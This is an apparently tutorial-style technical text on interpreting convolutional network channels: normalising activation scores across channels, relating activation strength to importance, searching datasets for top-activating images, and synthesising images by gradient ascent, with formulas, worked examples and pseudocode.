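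$$r_z(x)=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i: S_z(x_i)\le S_z(x)\,\}.$$

Image 1 is at 100% for P and at 60% for Q. Another option is to standardise, using the mean $m_z$ and standard deviation $s_z$ of the channel's scores over the dataset:

$$t_z(x)=\frac{S_z(x)-m_z}{s_z}.$$

P has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 13.5, so its standardised score is 1.93. Q's raw score equals its mean of 100, so its standardised score is 0.

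The third correction divides by the average over the layer's $C$ channels for the same image:

$$q_z(x)=\frac{S_z(x)}{\frac1C\sum_{j}S_j(x)} .$$

With only two channels, the average for image 1 is 68, which gives 0.53 for P and 1.47 for Q. The next table adds the effect of rescaling P by $c=3$.

| Score on image 1 | P | Q | P rescaled | Q after P's rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 36 | 100 | 324 | 100 |
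| Percentile | 100% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Standardised | 1.93 | 0 | 1.93 | 0 |
| Divided by channel average | 0.53 | 1.47 | 1.53 | 0.47 |

Percentiles and standardised scores pass this test because they compare a channel only with itself. Dividing by the average across channels fails it, because it divides every channel's score on an image by the same number and so leaves their order unchanged. It does remove effects common to the whole layer, so if a high-contrast photograph doubles every activation, each channel's share stays the same. This makes it useful for comparing one channel's relative strength on two images.

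The two corrections that work also have weaknesses. Percentiles discard the size of a lead, so every channel's top image is at 100%, however far ahead of the rest it is. If a channel doesn't respond to 95% of a dataset, any response, however weak, puts an image above the 95th percentile. Standardising preserves the size of the lead but depends on the form of the score. With $\sqrt S$ in place of S, P's standardised score on image 1 falls from 1.93 to 1.68, while its percentile stays the same. Both corrections also depend on the dataset. A dog-face channel's response to a photograph of a dog is exceptional if the other images show buildings, but not if they all show dogs. Both measure whether a response is unusual for the channel, so a channel that responds strongly to everything will never stand out.

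Comparing channels from layers with different map sizes also requires dividing S by HW, as in the previous section. A score of 338 is an average of 2 per cell on a 13 by 13 map but 0.5 on a 26 by 26 map. Percentiles and standardised scores don't need this step, because HW is constant within a column.

Layers also differ in how large their activations typically are, and dividing by HW leaves that difference in place. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, encountered this when they looked for channels to delete from a network. They ranked channels by mean activation, which already includes the division by HW, and the ranking favoured the middle layers. Their remedy was to divide each channel's value $\Theta_z$ by the length of the list of values for its layer:

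$$\hat\Theta_z=\frac{\Theta_z}{\sqrt{\sum_j\Theta_j^2}} .$$

This makes whole layers roughly comparable, but it doesn't change the order of channels within a layer, so it doesn't undo the rescaling of a single channel.

### Global response normalisation

Some networks compare channels by their spatial norms as part of their own calculation. Woo, Debnath and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNeXt V2*, introduced global response normalisation (GRN), a layer that does this. They were training a convolutional network to fill in photographs with 60% of each image hidden, and they found many dead, saturated or duplicate channels in the activation maps. They designed GRN to make channels compete.

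GRN works in three steps. It first reduces each channel's map $X_z$ to its norm, which is $\sqrt{S_z}$. It then divides this norm by the average norm of all the channels in the layer. Finally, it multiplies the map by the result and adds the original map back:

$$n_z=\frac{\sqrt{S_z}}{\frac1C\sum_j\sqrt{S_j}},\qquad X_z\;\leftarrow\;\gamma_z X_z n_z+\beta_z+X_z .$$

The network learns $\gamma_z$ and $\beta_z$ during training. Both start at zero, so at first the layer changes nothing.

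Suppose three channels have scores of 4, 16 and 36. Their norms are 2, 4 and 6, the average is 4, and the ratios $n_z$ are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If every $\gamma_z$ is 1 and every $\beta_z$ is 0, the layer multiplies the three maps by 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and the norms become 3, 8 and 15. The ratio of the strongest channel's norm to the weakest's rises from 3 to 5.

Woo and colleagues tested other ways of reducing the map to one number. The table gives the share of ImageNet validation images that the network classified correctly after pre-training and fine-tuning.

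| Reduction of each map | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No GRN | 83.7% |
| Average | 83.7% |
| L1 norm (sum of absolute values) | 84.3% |
| L2 norm ($\sqrt S$) | 84.6% |

Averaging gave no improvement over leaving the layer out. Woo and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that GELU outputs can be slightly negative, so positive and negative cells partly cancel in an average but not in either norm. L2's lead over L1 is small, about 150 of the 50,000 validation images. Standardising the norms across channels instead of dividing by their average worked almost as well, at 84.5%.

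GRN compares each channel's norm with the average, which an ordinary ReLU network does not do, so the rescaling argument no longer holds. Multiplying one channel by $c$ changes the average norm and therefore the multipliers of all the other channels, and dividing the next layer's weights by $c$ no longer restores the original output. Training has to find relative channel sizes that suit this comparison, so the network's output depends on $n_z$.

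The layer is still used, particularly in medical imaging. *MedNeXt-v2* (2025) extends it to three-dimensional scans by taking the L2 norm over a volume. *Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning for Domain-specific Gastrointestinal Disease Recognition* (2026) builds on a ConvNeXt V2 network with 89 million parameters.

### Gated Channel Transformation

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Gated Channel Transformation for Visual Recognition*, had used the same norm earlier, in a layer known as GCT. Apart from a tiny constant that keeps the square roots differentiable, its formulas are

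$$s_z=\alpha_z\sqrt{S_z},\qquad \hat s_z=\frac{s_z}{\sqrt{\frac1C\sum_j s_j^2}},\qquad X_z\;\leftarrow\;X_z\,\bigl[1+\tanh(\gamma_z\hat s_z+\beta_z)\bigr].$$

The function tanh keeps its result between −1 and 1, so the layer can only scale a map by a factor between 0 and 2. The learned weight $\alpha_z$ matters most for comparing channels. It multiplies the norm before the comparison, so training can adjust how much each channel's norm counts relative to the others. If one channel's activations triple, dividing its $\alpha_z$ by 3 restores the old comparison. GRN has no corresponding weight.

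A positive $\gamma_z$ amplifies channels that are strong relative to the others, while a negative $\gamma_z$ shrinks them, which makes the channels' strengths more even. In a trained ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues found that $\gamma_z$ was negative on average in early layers and positive in later ones. They suggest that early layers, which detect general textures and edges, benefit from keeping many channels active, while later layers benefit from competition between channels.

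They also compared three norms in this network. Without GCT, it misclassified 23.8% of ImageNet's validation images. The error fell to 23.1% with the maximum, 22.8% with the L1 norm and 22.7% with the L2 norm. GCT normally receives maps after ReLU, where the L1 norm is just the sum, which is equivalent to an average. Averaging therefore worked nearly as well as squaring here, unlike in ConvNeXt V2, and it was faster, at 484 images per second compared with 425. L2 did better by 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points in the two experiments. This is weak evidence for using squares, and it concerns how accurately networks classify images rather than how well channels are explained.

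### Instance normalisation

There is one place in a network where S can't rank anything. Instance normalisation, a layer common in style-transfer networks, takes each channel's map for each image, subtracts the map's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$. The new map has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. By the identity $S=HW(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$, its score is

$$S=HW\,(0+1)=HW .$$

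A channel with a 13 by 13 map then scores 169 on every photograph. If the layer also applies a learned scale $g$ and shift $h$, the score is $HW(g^2+h^2)$, which still doesn't depend on the image. The only exception is a flat map, which has no variation to rescale.

Yang and colleagues noticed that an average is constant after instance normalisation and gave this as a reason to use a norm instead. This reason holds for the L1 norm but not for the L2 norm they preferred, which is also constant. For example, image B, with a single 5 among zeros, and image C, with four 3s, both have S = 16 after instance normalisation, while their L1 norms are 7.7 and 13.9. The paper's experiments avoid this problem because a ReLU before GCT sets the negative cells to zero, so the scores differ again, at 15 for B and 12 for C. But C had the higher score before instance normalisation, so a score taken after the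 ReLU can still rank channels differently from a score taken on the original maps.

### Strength and importance

A channel can respond strongly to an image without affecting the network's output, for example when the next layer gives it a weight of zero. A channel's importance is its effect on the output, and measuring that effect requires an intervention or a gradient.

The direct method is ablation: switch the channel off, run the network again and record how much the output changes. With thousands of channels this takes a long time, so Molchanov and colleagues approximate it. Let $F$ be the output of interest, such as a class's logit or the training loss. Replacing the whole map with zeros changes $F$ by approximately

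$$F(0)-F(A)\;\approx\;-\sum_p A_p\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial A_p}.$$

The sum multiplies each activation by its gradient, so rescaling does not change it. Suppose each of the four active cells of image C has a gradient of 0.5. The sum is 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6. After rescaling with $c=3$, the activations are 9 and the gradients are 0.5/3, so the sum is still 4 × 9 × 0.5/3 = 6, while S rises from 36 to 324. The gradient also has a sign. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that activations after ReLU are never negative, although the unit may be evidence for or against a class.

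Their paper contains a direct comparison. They took a GoogLeNet network and 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph and each measure of importance, they selected the ten highest-ranked channels, ablated them one at a time and recorded the drop in the logit of the predicted class. They then calculated how well each measure correlated with the drops:

| Measure | Correlation with ablation |
|---|---|
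| Activation | 0.07 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |

Conductance is their own measure, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. They acknowledge that the test favours gradient times activation, because removing one channel at a time is much like computing a gradient. The figure for activation may also be somewhat low because it covers only the ten strongest channels per image, and narrowing the range usually shrinks a correlation.

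In a second test, they trained small classifiers to tell five kinds of object apart using only a few selected channels. Over four such tasks, accuracy was 46.5% with five channels chosen by activation and 68.9% with five chosen by conductance.

Strength did better in some of the networks that Molchanov and colleagues studied. They removed each of the 4,224 channels of VGG-16, which they had adapted to recognise 200 species of birds, and recorded the absolute change in the loss. Within a layer, the rank correlation with this change was 0.56 for a channel's mean activation, 0.57 for the standard deviation of its activations and 0.73 for gradient times activation. For AlexNet on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.09, 0.19 and 0.58. They didn't test S, but S combines the mean and the standard deviation, so it would probably have done about as well. When they ranked the channels of all VGG-16's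 layers together, the correlation for mean activation was only 0.35, and the layer-wise normalisation described above raised it to 0.64.

So strength can be a fair guide to importance in one network and almost useless in another. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) found similar variation for measures based on information theory, which tracked importance well in ReLU networks trained with dropout and a weight penalty, but poorly in networks trained with batch normalisation.

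In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) came closest to testing S. They estimated each channel's average contribution to accuracy when many combinations of other channels were missing, which also reveals channels that matter only together. In Inception-v3, a network with 17,216 channels, removing the ten channels with the highest contributions cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, while removing twenty random ones had no effect. For four classes, including zebra and dumbbell, removing the channels whose responses had the largest L2 norms did less damage than removing those with the highest contributions.

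They remove a channel by replacing its output with its average over a set of images, whereas Molchanov replaces it with zeros. If a channel responds equally strongly to everything, using the average changes nothing, but using zeros may ruin the network's calculations. A channel's importance therefore also depends on how removal is defined, though rescaling doesn't affect it under either definition.

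Removing a channel also tests only the network as currently trained. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) examined networks that were trained further after some of their channels were removed. The removed channels' gradient-times-activation scores barely correlated with final accuracy (0.046), presumably because the remaining channels can learn to compensate.

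## Finding the top-k images in a dataset

A search for top-k images compares images only within one channel, so it doesn't need the corrections used to compare channels. It requires a trained network, a dataset and one pass through the images.

### The algorithm

The researcher first fixes the preprocessing, because the network needs inputs of one size and every image should get the same treatment. One example is AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. The *alexnet* page in the documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, describes preprocessing that resizes the photograph to 256 pixels, crops it to the central 224 by 224 pixels, scales the pixel values to between 0 and 1, then subtracts an average colour and divides by a standard deviation.

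The search covers only the part of each image inside the crop. A 4:3 photograph measures 341 by 256 pixels after resizing, so the crop discards 43% of it, and even a perfect dog face near the edge gets no score. Training programs often crop and flip images at random. The researcher has to turn this off for the search, or the same photograph can score differently from one run to the next.

The program then runs each image through the network once, up to the layer under study. It reduces each channel's map to a score and compares that score with the lowest on the channel's list of the k best so far.

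```
for each channel z:
    best[z] = empty list              # will hold up to k pairs (score, image number)

for each image i in the dataset:
    x = preprocess(image i)
    A = activation maps of the chosen layer for x, after ReLU
    for each channel z:
        S = sum of the squared entries of A[z]
        if best[z] has fewer than k pairs:
            add (S, i) to best[z]
        else if S > lowest score in best[z]:
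            replace the lowest pair with (S, i)

for each channel z:
    sort best[z] from high to low and display its images
```

In the previous section, channel Q scored 100, 140, 120, 80 and 60 on five images. With k = 2, the list holds images 1 and 2 after two steps. Image 3 then replaces image 1, because it scores 120 and image 1 scores only 100. Images 4 and 5 score lower than both images in the list, so the final list is image 2 followed by image 3.

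The lists need few updates. If the images come in random order, the i-th image has a chance of $k/i$ of being among the k best so far. For k = 10 and the 1,281,167 images of ImageNet's training set, the expected number of replacements per channel is

$$\sum_{i=11}^{1{,}281{,}167}\frac{10}{i}\approx 117 .$$

For almost every image, the program makes only one comparison per channel. The work is also easy to divide among computers. If eight computers each find a channel's ten best images in an eighth of the dataset, the ten best of those eighty are the ten best overall.

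### Storage and time

AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels with maps of 13 by 13 cells, so one image produces 43,264 numbers. In 32-bit format, each number takes four bytes.

| What the program keeps | Amount | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Every activation map | 55.4 billion numbers | 222 GB |
| Every score | 328 million numbers | 1.3 GB |
| Ten best images per channel | 2,560 pairs of score and image number | 20 KB |

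Only the last row is necessary. It is still worth keeping all the scores, which take up 1.3 GB, because they are required for computing percentiles and standardised scores, and for increasing k later. There is little reason to keep the maps, because a researcher who wants to see them for the top images can run those images, at most 2,560, through the network again.

In *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, Zhou and Kainz (2018) object that running the whole training set through a network is very time-consuming. Their timings suggest that whether this is so depends on the network. On a Tesla K80 graphics card, AlexNet took 342 milliseconds for a batch of 160 images, so ImageNet's 8,008 batches would take about 46 minutes, plus the time to read the images from disk. VGG-16 took 3,301 milliseconds per batch and would need more than seven hours.

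One pass can also score the channels of every layer, and PyTorch's AlexNet has 1,152 channels in its five convolutional layers. Gradient ascent has to run separately for each unit, so searching the dataset may take less computation for a survey of a whole network.

Their other objection, which faster hardware doesn't address, is that the procedure doesn't measure what the top images have in common. People have to judge this by eye and can make mistakes or disagree.

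### From a cell to a region of the image

The map also shows roughly where in a photograph the channel responded. The simplest way to show this is to stretch the 13 by 13 map to 224 by 224 pixels by interpolation and lay it over the photograph as a heat map. Zhou and Kainz describe the same step for Grad-CAM, which combines all the maps of a layer into one picture of the evidence for a class. A single channel has only one map, so it can be displayed without combining anything.

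A heat map looks more precise than it is. On the stretched map, each cell covers about 17 pixels in each direction, but the cell's value depends on a much larger area, its receptive field. The size of this area follows from the kernels and strides of the layers below. Let $r$ be the width of the receptive field in pixels and $j$ the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells. Both are 1 for the input image. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from images, uses the standard formulas for a layer with kernel size $k_l$ and stride $s_l$:

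$$r_l=r_{l-1}+(k_l-1)\,j_{l-1},\qquad j_l=j_{l-1}\,s_l .$$

A kernel that is $k_l$ cells wide spans $k_l-1$ gaps between cells, and each gap is $j_{l-1}$ pixels wide. Pooling layers count as well, because they also combine neighbouring cells. ReLU works on one cell at a time and changes nothing. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet* lists the kernel sizes and strides:

| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Receptive field $r$ | Spacing $j$ |
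|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 | 4 | 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 | 4 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 | 8 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 1 | 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 | 8 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 51 + 2 × 8 = 67 | 16 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 67 + 2 × 16 = 99 | 16 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 99 + 2 × 16 = 131 | 16 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 131 + 2 × 16 = 163 | 16 |

A cell in the fifth layer therefore depends on 163 by 163 pixels, slightly more than half the area of the input. The pooling layer that follows widens each side to 163 + 2 × 16 = 195 pixels, which matches the figure in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013).

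To crop the photograph, a program must also know where the receptive field lies. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that the left edge for cell number $u$, counting from zero, is at pixel $ju-P$. Here $P$ is the sum of the paddings of all the layers, each multiplied by the spacing of the cells that the layer receives. For AlexNet's fifth layer,

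$$P=2\times1+2\times8+1\times16+1\times16+1\times16=66,$$

so cell $u$ covers the pixels from $16u-66$ to $16u+96$. The middle cell, number 6, covers pixels 30 to 192. The first cell covers −66 to 96, which means that 66 of its 163 columns lie outside the image. Only cells 5, 6 and 7 have fields that fit inside the image. That makes 9 of the 169 cells in two dimensions, so a crop around any other cell is either smaller than 163 by 163 pixels or has a blank margin.

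Pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the cell more than pixels near the edge because, as Araujo and colleagues explain, they can affect it by more paths through the network. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that this influence follows a Gaussian curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured how much of the theoretical receptive field affects a unit's activation in two networks with AlexNet's architecture. They covered part of each of the unit's top images with an 11 by 11 pixel patch, moving it three pixels at a time to make about 5,000 altered copies per image. They mapped how much the unit's activation changed at each patch position, centred the maps on the unit's strongest response, and averaged them. In the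 network trained on ImageNet, the measured receptive fields after the last pooling layer were on average 70 pixels wide, compared with 195 in theory, so they covered about 13% of the theoretical area.

For the 2,560 top images of AlexNet's fifth layer, the measurement would take 12.8 million forward passes, ten times as many as the search itself. The theoretical field needs no forward passes and always contains everything that affected the cell, but much of it may have had almost no effect.

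### When a crop misleads

If the score is the maximum $M$, as in Zeiler and Fergus's patches, a crop around the strongest cell is a good display because it contains every pixel that affected the score.

The strongest cell, with activation $M$, contributes a fraction $M^2/S$ of the score $S$. In the earlier example of three 4 by 4 maps, this fraction was 100% for image B, which had a single active cell, 25% for image C, and about 6% for image A, where all sixteen cells were equally active.

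The share can be much smaller on a map of 13 by 13 cells. Suppose a photograph of gravel gives all 169 cells the value 2, so S is 169 × 4 = 676. Another photograph has one cell with the value 20 and zeros elsewhere, so S is 400. The gravel ranks higher, but the channel responds to any one patch of it only a tenth as strongly as to the best spot in the other photograph. A person who saw only crops around the top cells would probably take the gravel patch for the channel's best match, because the crop doesn't show that gravel covers the whole image, which is why the score is high.

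Cropping to a larger block of cells doesn't help much in this network. A block $n$ cells wide has a receptive field $163+16(n-1)$ pixels wide, which at five cells is 227 pixels, wider than the input. For rankings by S, showing the whole preprocessed image with the map laid over it is safer. If the ratio $M^2/S$ were printed beside each image, the viewer could tell whether the score comes from one spot or from a large area.

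### Training images or held-out images

Nanfack and colleagues took the top ten images for AlexNet's channels from ImageNet's training set, while Zeiler and Fergus used the validation set. The network had not trained on the validation images, so a high score cannot come from it having memorised the photograph.

The training set is more likely to contain rare patterns because it has about 26 times as many images as the validation set's 50,000. If a pattern occurs in one photograph out of 100,000, the training set should contain about thirteen examples. The validation set has a 61% chance of containing none, in which case the channel's top images would show something else. The search takes little compute, so a researcher can run it on both sets and check whether the top images show the same themes.

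### What the dataset contains

A search can only find images that are in the dataset, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that many informative images may be missing because the space of possible images is so vast.

The choice of dataset can hide differences between networks. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues trained one network on ImageNet's objects and another of the same design on Places, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms and streets. They then gave both networks about 200,000 images, roughly half showing objects and half showing scenes, and found the 100 images that activated each layer most on average. In an early layer, 55% of the object network's top images and 47% of the scene network's came from the object half. In the last layer before the output, the figures were 78% and 24%. If they had searched ImageNet alone, they would have missed this difference, because all the top images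 for both networks would have been object photographs.

A single unexpected photograph can help distinguish between two explanations of what a unit detects. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose synthetic image suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. Its dataset images included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur, which is consistent with the unit responding to fur-like texture. Photographs of dogs could not have separated these explanations, because they contain both the heads and the fur.

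### Near-duplicates

Large photo collections often contain duplicates or several shots taken seconds apart. These images get nearly equal scores, so they rank next to each other and take up places without adding information. With k = 10, three shots of the same bird leave only seven places for other images.

Girshick and colleagues had an extreme form of this problem because they ranked regions instead of whole photographs. They used a program that proposes about 2,000 rectangles per image that may contain an object, and many of these rectangles overlap. They recorded a unit's activation on about 10 million regions from held-out images and sorted the regions by activation. Then they applied non-maximum suppression, which goes down the ranking and drops any region that overlaps too much with one already selected. Overlap is usually measured as the area two rectangles share divided by the total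 area they cover.

The remaining regions showed that some units responded to people or text, and others to dot arrays or shiny reflections. Girshick and colleagues displayed the regions separately instead of averaging them, so that a viewer could see different kinds of pattern that the same unit responded to.

Non-maximum suppression removes repeats within a photograph but not copies stored as separate files. A program can filter out those copies by using an encoder such as CLIP to turn each image into a vector, then skipping any image whose vector is almost the same as that of an image already selected. Nanfack and colleagues use CLIP in a similar way to measure how alike two sets of top images are. With either filter, the running list has to be longer than k, perhaps 50 images for a final ten, because the filter will remove some of them.

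### The size of k

Ten images are about 0.0008% of ImageNet's training set. An average class has 1,281 images, so less than 1% of one class could fill a channel's whole list. If a channel responds to dogs and slightly less strongly to cars, all ten images may show dogs. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the nine images usually shown for a unit may likewise reflect only one of several types of feature it responds to.

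A very small k also makes the result unstable. Zeiler and Fergus tracked only the strongest training image for each channel as their network trained, and the picture changed abruptly whenever a different image became the strongest. A longer list changes more gradually, since a new image replaces only one of its entries.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used a much larger k, showing online workers a unit's 60 strongest images and asking them to name the common theme and mark the images that didn't fit it. Nine images would hardly be enough to estimate how common exceptions are. But 60 images would still be only 0.005% of ImageNet, so with a larger k we learn more about a unit's strongest responses but still little about its ordinary ones.

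The same k also selects a different fraction of the images in datasets of different sizes. Ten images are 0.02% of the validation set, so a top-ten list is less selective there than in the training set. Selecting the same fraction of the training set would require a k of about 256.

### Image contrast

A vivid photograph can outrank a better match that happens to be faint. For a first-layer filter with weights $w$ and no bias, the activation on a patch $x$ is

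$$w\cdot x=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\varphi ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two as vectors, so $\cos\varphi$ measures how well the patch matches the filter. Let $w$ have a norm of 1. A faint patch with a norm of 1 and a match of 0.9 gives an activation of 0.9. A patch with twice the contrast has a norm of 2, so even with a match of only 0.5 it gives an activation of 1 and wins. Under S, doubling the contrast of an image quadruples its score. Biases make this relation inexact in deeper layers, but the advantage of high-contrast images can remain.

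Giving all patches the same norm makes the ranking depend only on how well each patch matches the filter. Erhan and colleagues imposed the same condition on synthetic images in 2009.

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, searched for the top images of real neurons in macaque monkeys. A monkey can't view a million images in one recording session, so they used "digital twins", neural networks trained to predict how each recorded neuron responds to an image. They kept only neurons whose predicted and recorded responses to new images had a correlation above 0.4. This left 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate area. They rescaled 1.2 million ImageNet images so that each had the same norm inside the neuron's receptive field, then ran them through the twins.

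This step has no exact equivalent for a whole convolutional channel. A channel in AlexNet's fifth layer, for example, has 169 overlapping receptive fields, and no single rescaling of a photograph gives them all the same norm. Fixing the norm of the whole image is a rough substitute, but it amplifies the noise in nearly blank photographs, and that noise might then give them high scores.

### The least activating images

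For each neuron, Lad and colleagues collected the 15 most activating images. They also collected the 15 least activating images for neurons whose responses were not too skewed towards rare peaks, which were 343 of the 438 neurons in V1 and 166 of the 205 in V4. They excluded the rest because a neuron that is almost always silent has no activity to suppress, so its lowest-ranked images carry little information. Among the included neurons, the least activating images resembled one another about as much as the most activating ones did. A neuron could therefore have one kind of pattern that excites it and another that suppresses it.

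As with a silent neuron, a ReLU channel can score exactly zero on thousands of images, which makes the "bottom fifteen" an arbitrary choice among them. A search for images that suppress the channel therefore has to rank by the mean pre-activation instead.

Lad and colleagues then tested whether words could capture what the images had in common. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote a short description of the shared features from captions of a neuron's 15 images. An image generator drew new pictures from the description, and the digital twin predicted the neuron's response to them. A program also tried different rotations, sizes and positions for each picture, because the descriptions often left these out. Randomly chosen images got the same adjustments for comparison. The table gives the share of neurons for which the response to the best picture was in the most extreme 5% of responses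 to natural images.

| Area | Aim | Pictures from descriptions | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | activate | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | suppress | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | activate | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | suppress | 56.6% | 23.5% |

Fifteen images were therefore enough to find a feature that drives most of these neurons strongly. But the criterion is much looser than the one used to select the original images. The top 5% of 1.2 million images is 60,000, so an image can pass the test and still fall far short of the top fifteen. Suppression in V1 worked less well, and Lad and colleagues suggest that words may be too coarse to describe exact orientations and fine stripe patterns.

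The test was also done only in simulation, and the monkeys never saw the new pictures. All the photographs came from ImageNet, which overlaps heavily with the training data of the captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap could inflate the success rates, and they call for repeating the test with other kinds of images, such as scientific images and art.

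## Synthesising an image by gradient ascent

Gradient ascent makes a new image, unlike a dataset search. It works because a convolutional network is differentiable with respect to its input. Training uses backpropagation to compute how each weight affects the error, and the same method can compute how each pixel affects a channel's score.

### The loop

The program starts with an image of random noise. It runs the image through the network, reduces the channel's activation map to a score, computes the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel, and changes the pixel values by a small step along the gradient. It repeats these steps, usually hundreds or thousands of times.

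```
x = random noise
repeat T times:
    A = activation map of the chosen channel for x
    s = score of A                    # the mean, S or another smooth score
    g = gradient of s with respect to x
    x = x + step_size * g
return x
```

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $g$ has 150,528 entries, and one forward and one backward pass compute them all. If the score is S, the most active cells have the most influence on these entries.

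*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) shows three stages of such a run, which targeted a ResNet-18 feature that responds to golf balls. The noise first turned into circular shapes, and the final image showed objects with the texture of a golf ball.

### A unit with two weights

The smallest useful example has an image of two pixels and a unit with weights $w=(3,4)$ and no bias. Let the image have norm 1, so that it can be written as $x=(\cos t,\sin t)$. The activation is then

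$$w\cdot x=3\cos t+4\sin t .$$

Its derivative, $-3\sin t+4\cos t$, is zero when $\tan t=4/3$, which holds at two points on the circle. At (0.6, 0.8) the activation is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, the maximum, and at (−0.6, −0.8) it is −5, the minimum. The maximiser is $w$ divided by its length, 5, which agrees with the general formula for first-layer units.

Gradient ascent finds the same answer. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Suppose the search starts at (1, 0), moves by 0.1 times the gradient at each step and then divides the image by its norm to bring it back to length 1:

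| Step | Image | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 1 | (0.956, 0.294) | 4.04 |
| 2 | (0.875, 0.484) | 4.56 |
| 3 | (0.799, 0.601) | 4.80 |

If the score is the square of the pre-activation, (−0.6, −0.8) is also a solution, because (−5)² and 5² are both 25. For an edge detector, this second solution would be the reversed edge. The starting point determines which solution the search finds. The gradient of the square is $2(w\cdot x)\,w$, which points opposite to $w$ when the pre-activation is negative, so a search that starts at (−1, 0) ends at (−0.6, −0.8).

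Applying ReLU before squaring removes the second solution, but a search that starts at (−1, 0) never moves, because the rectified activation and its gradient are both zero there. This is less of a concern for a whole channel, since random noise will probably activate at least a few of its cells.

### Why the plain loop produces noise

In a deep network, plain gradient ascent rarely gives a recognisable picture. *Feature Visualization* describes the typical result as noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns, in which pixel values change over very short distances. Adjusting the step size doesn't remove them. After a long run, some of what the unit detects tends to appear too, but the patterns still dominate.

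One cause is the number of pixels. Suppose a unit has 150,528 weights with an average absolute value of 0.01. Changing every pixel by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in the direction of its weight's sign raises the activation by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. A person would hardly notice the change. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail, rely on the same effect. Fel, Boissin and colleagues note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) that these patterns are less common in networks trained to resist such attacks.

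Strided convolution and pooling also contribute, because they make the gradient itself uneven. If a kernel is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, the pixels along a row lie alternately under one kernel position and under two. The gradient for a pixel sums one contribution from each position that covers it, so in two dimensions neighbouring pixels receive one, two or four contributions. In AlexNet's first layer, the number is four, six or nine. Max pooling makes the gradient even more uneven, because it passes the gradient only to the largest value in each window.

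This produces a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the loop repeatedly adds to the image. Olah and colleagues consider this an important part of the explanation but say they don't fully understand why the patterns form.

### Smoothing the image

The early remedies penalised fine detail directly. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced one of them in 2015, a penalty on total variation. For a greyscale image, one version is

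$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{i,j}\Big(|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}|+|x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|\Big),$$

and the program subtracts a multiple of this from the score. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 costs 5, while the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 costs only 1. Noise is therefore expensive and a single clean edge is cheap.

Another version squares the differences. The clean edge still has a penalty of 1, but a gradual ramp of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 has a penalty of only 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. This version therefore favours soft edges over sharp ones.

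Blurring the image a little after every step has a similar effect. An image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, and a blur multiplies the strength of each wave by a factor $b$, which is smaller for finer waves. Suppose the gradient adds $g$ to a wave's strength at each step. The strength $a$ settles where $a=b(a+g)$, which gives

$$a=\frac{b}{1-b}\,g .$$

A broad wave with $b=0.99$ grows to $99g$. A fine wave with $b=0.5$ never gets beyond $g$, however long the search runs.

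Neither method separates noise from real detail. If a channel detects fine fur or sharp outlines, smoothing weakens these along with the artefacts, so the picture's softness comes from the penalty. A bilateral filter, which averages only neighbouring pixels with similar values, preserves strong edges better, and Tyka used one in 2016.

### Random shifts, rotations and changes of size

A second remedy, also from 2015, moves the image by a few random pixels before each pass through the network. The program then looks for an image that scores well on average over many such transformations:

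$$x^*=\underset{x}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[s(\tau(x))\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average.

When vertical stripes one pixel wide alternate between light and dark, shifting them sideways by one pixel swaps light and dark. If the network responds to the stripes only in one exact alignment, the gradients from different shifts push the pixel values in opposite directions and largely cancel. A dog's ear 40 pixels wide looks almost the same after such a shift, so its gradients add up. Small rotations and changes of size disrupt other fine alignments in the same way.

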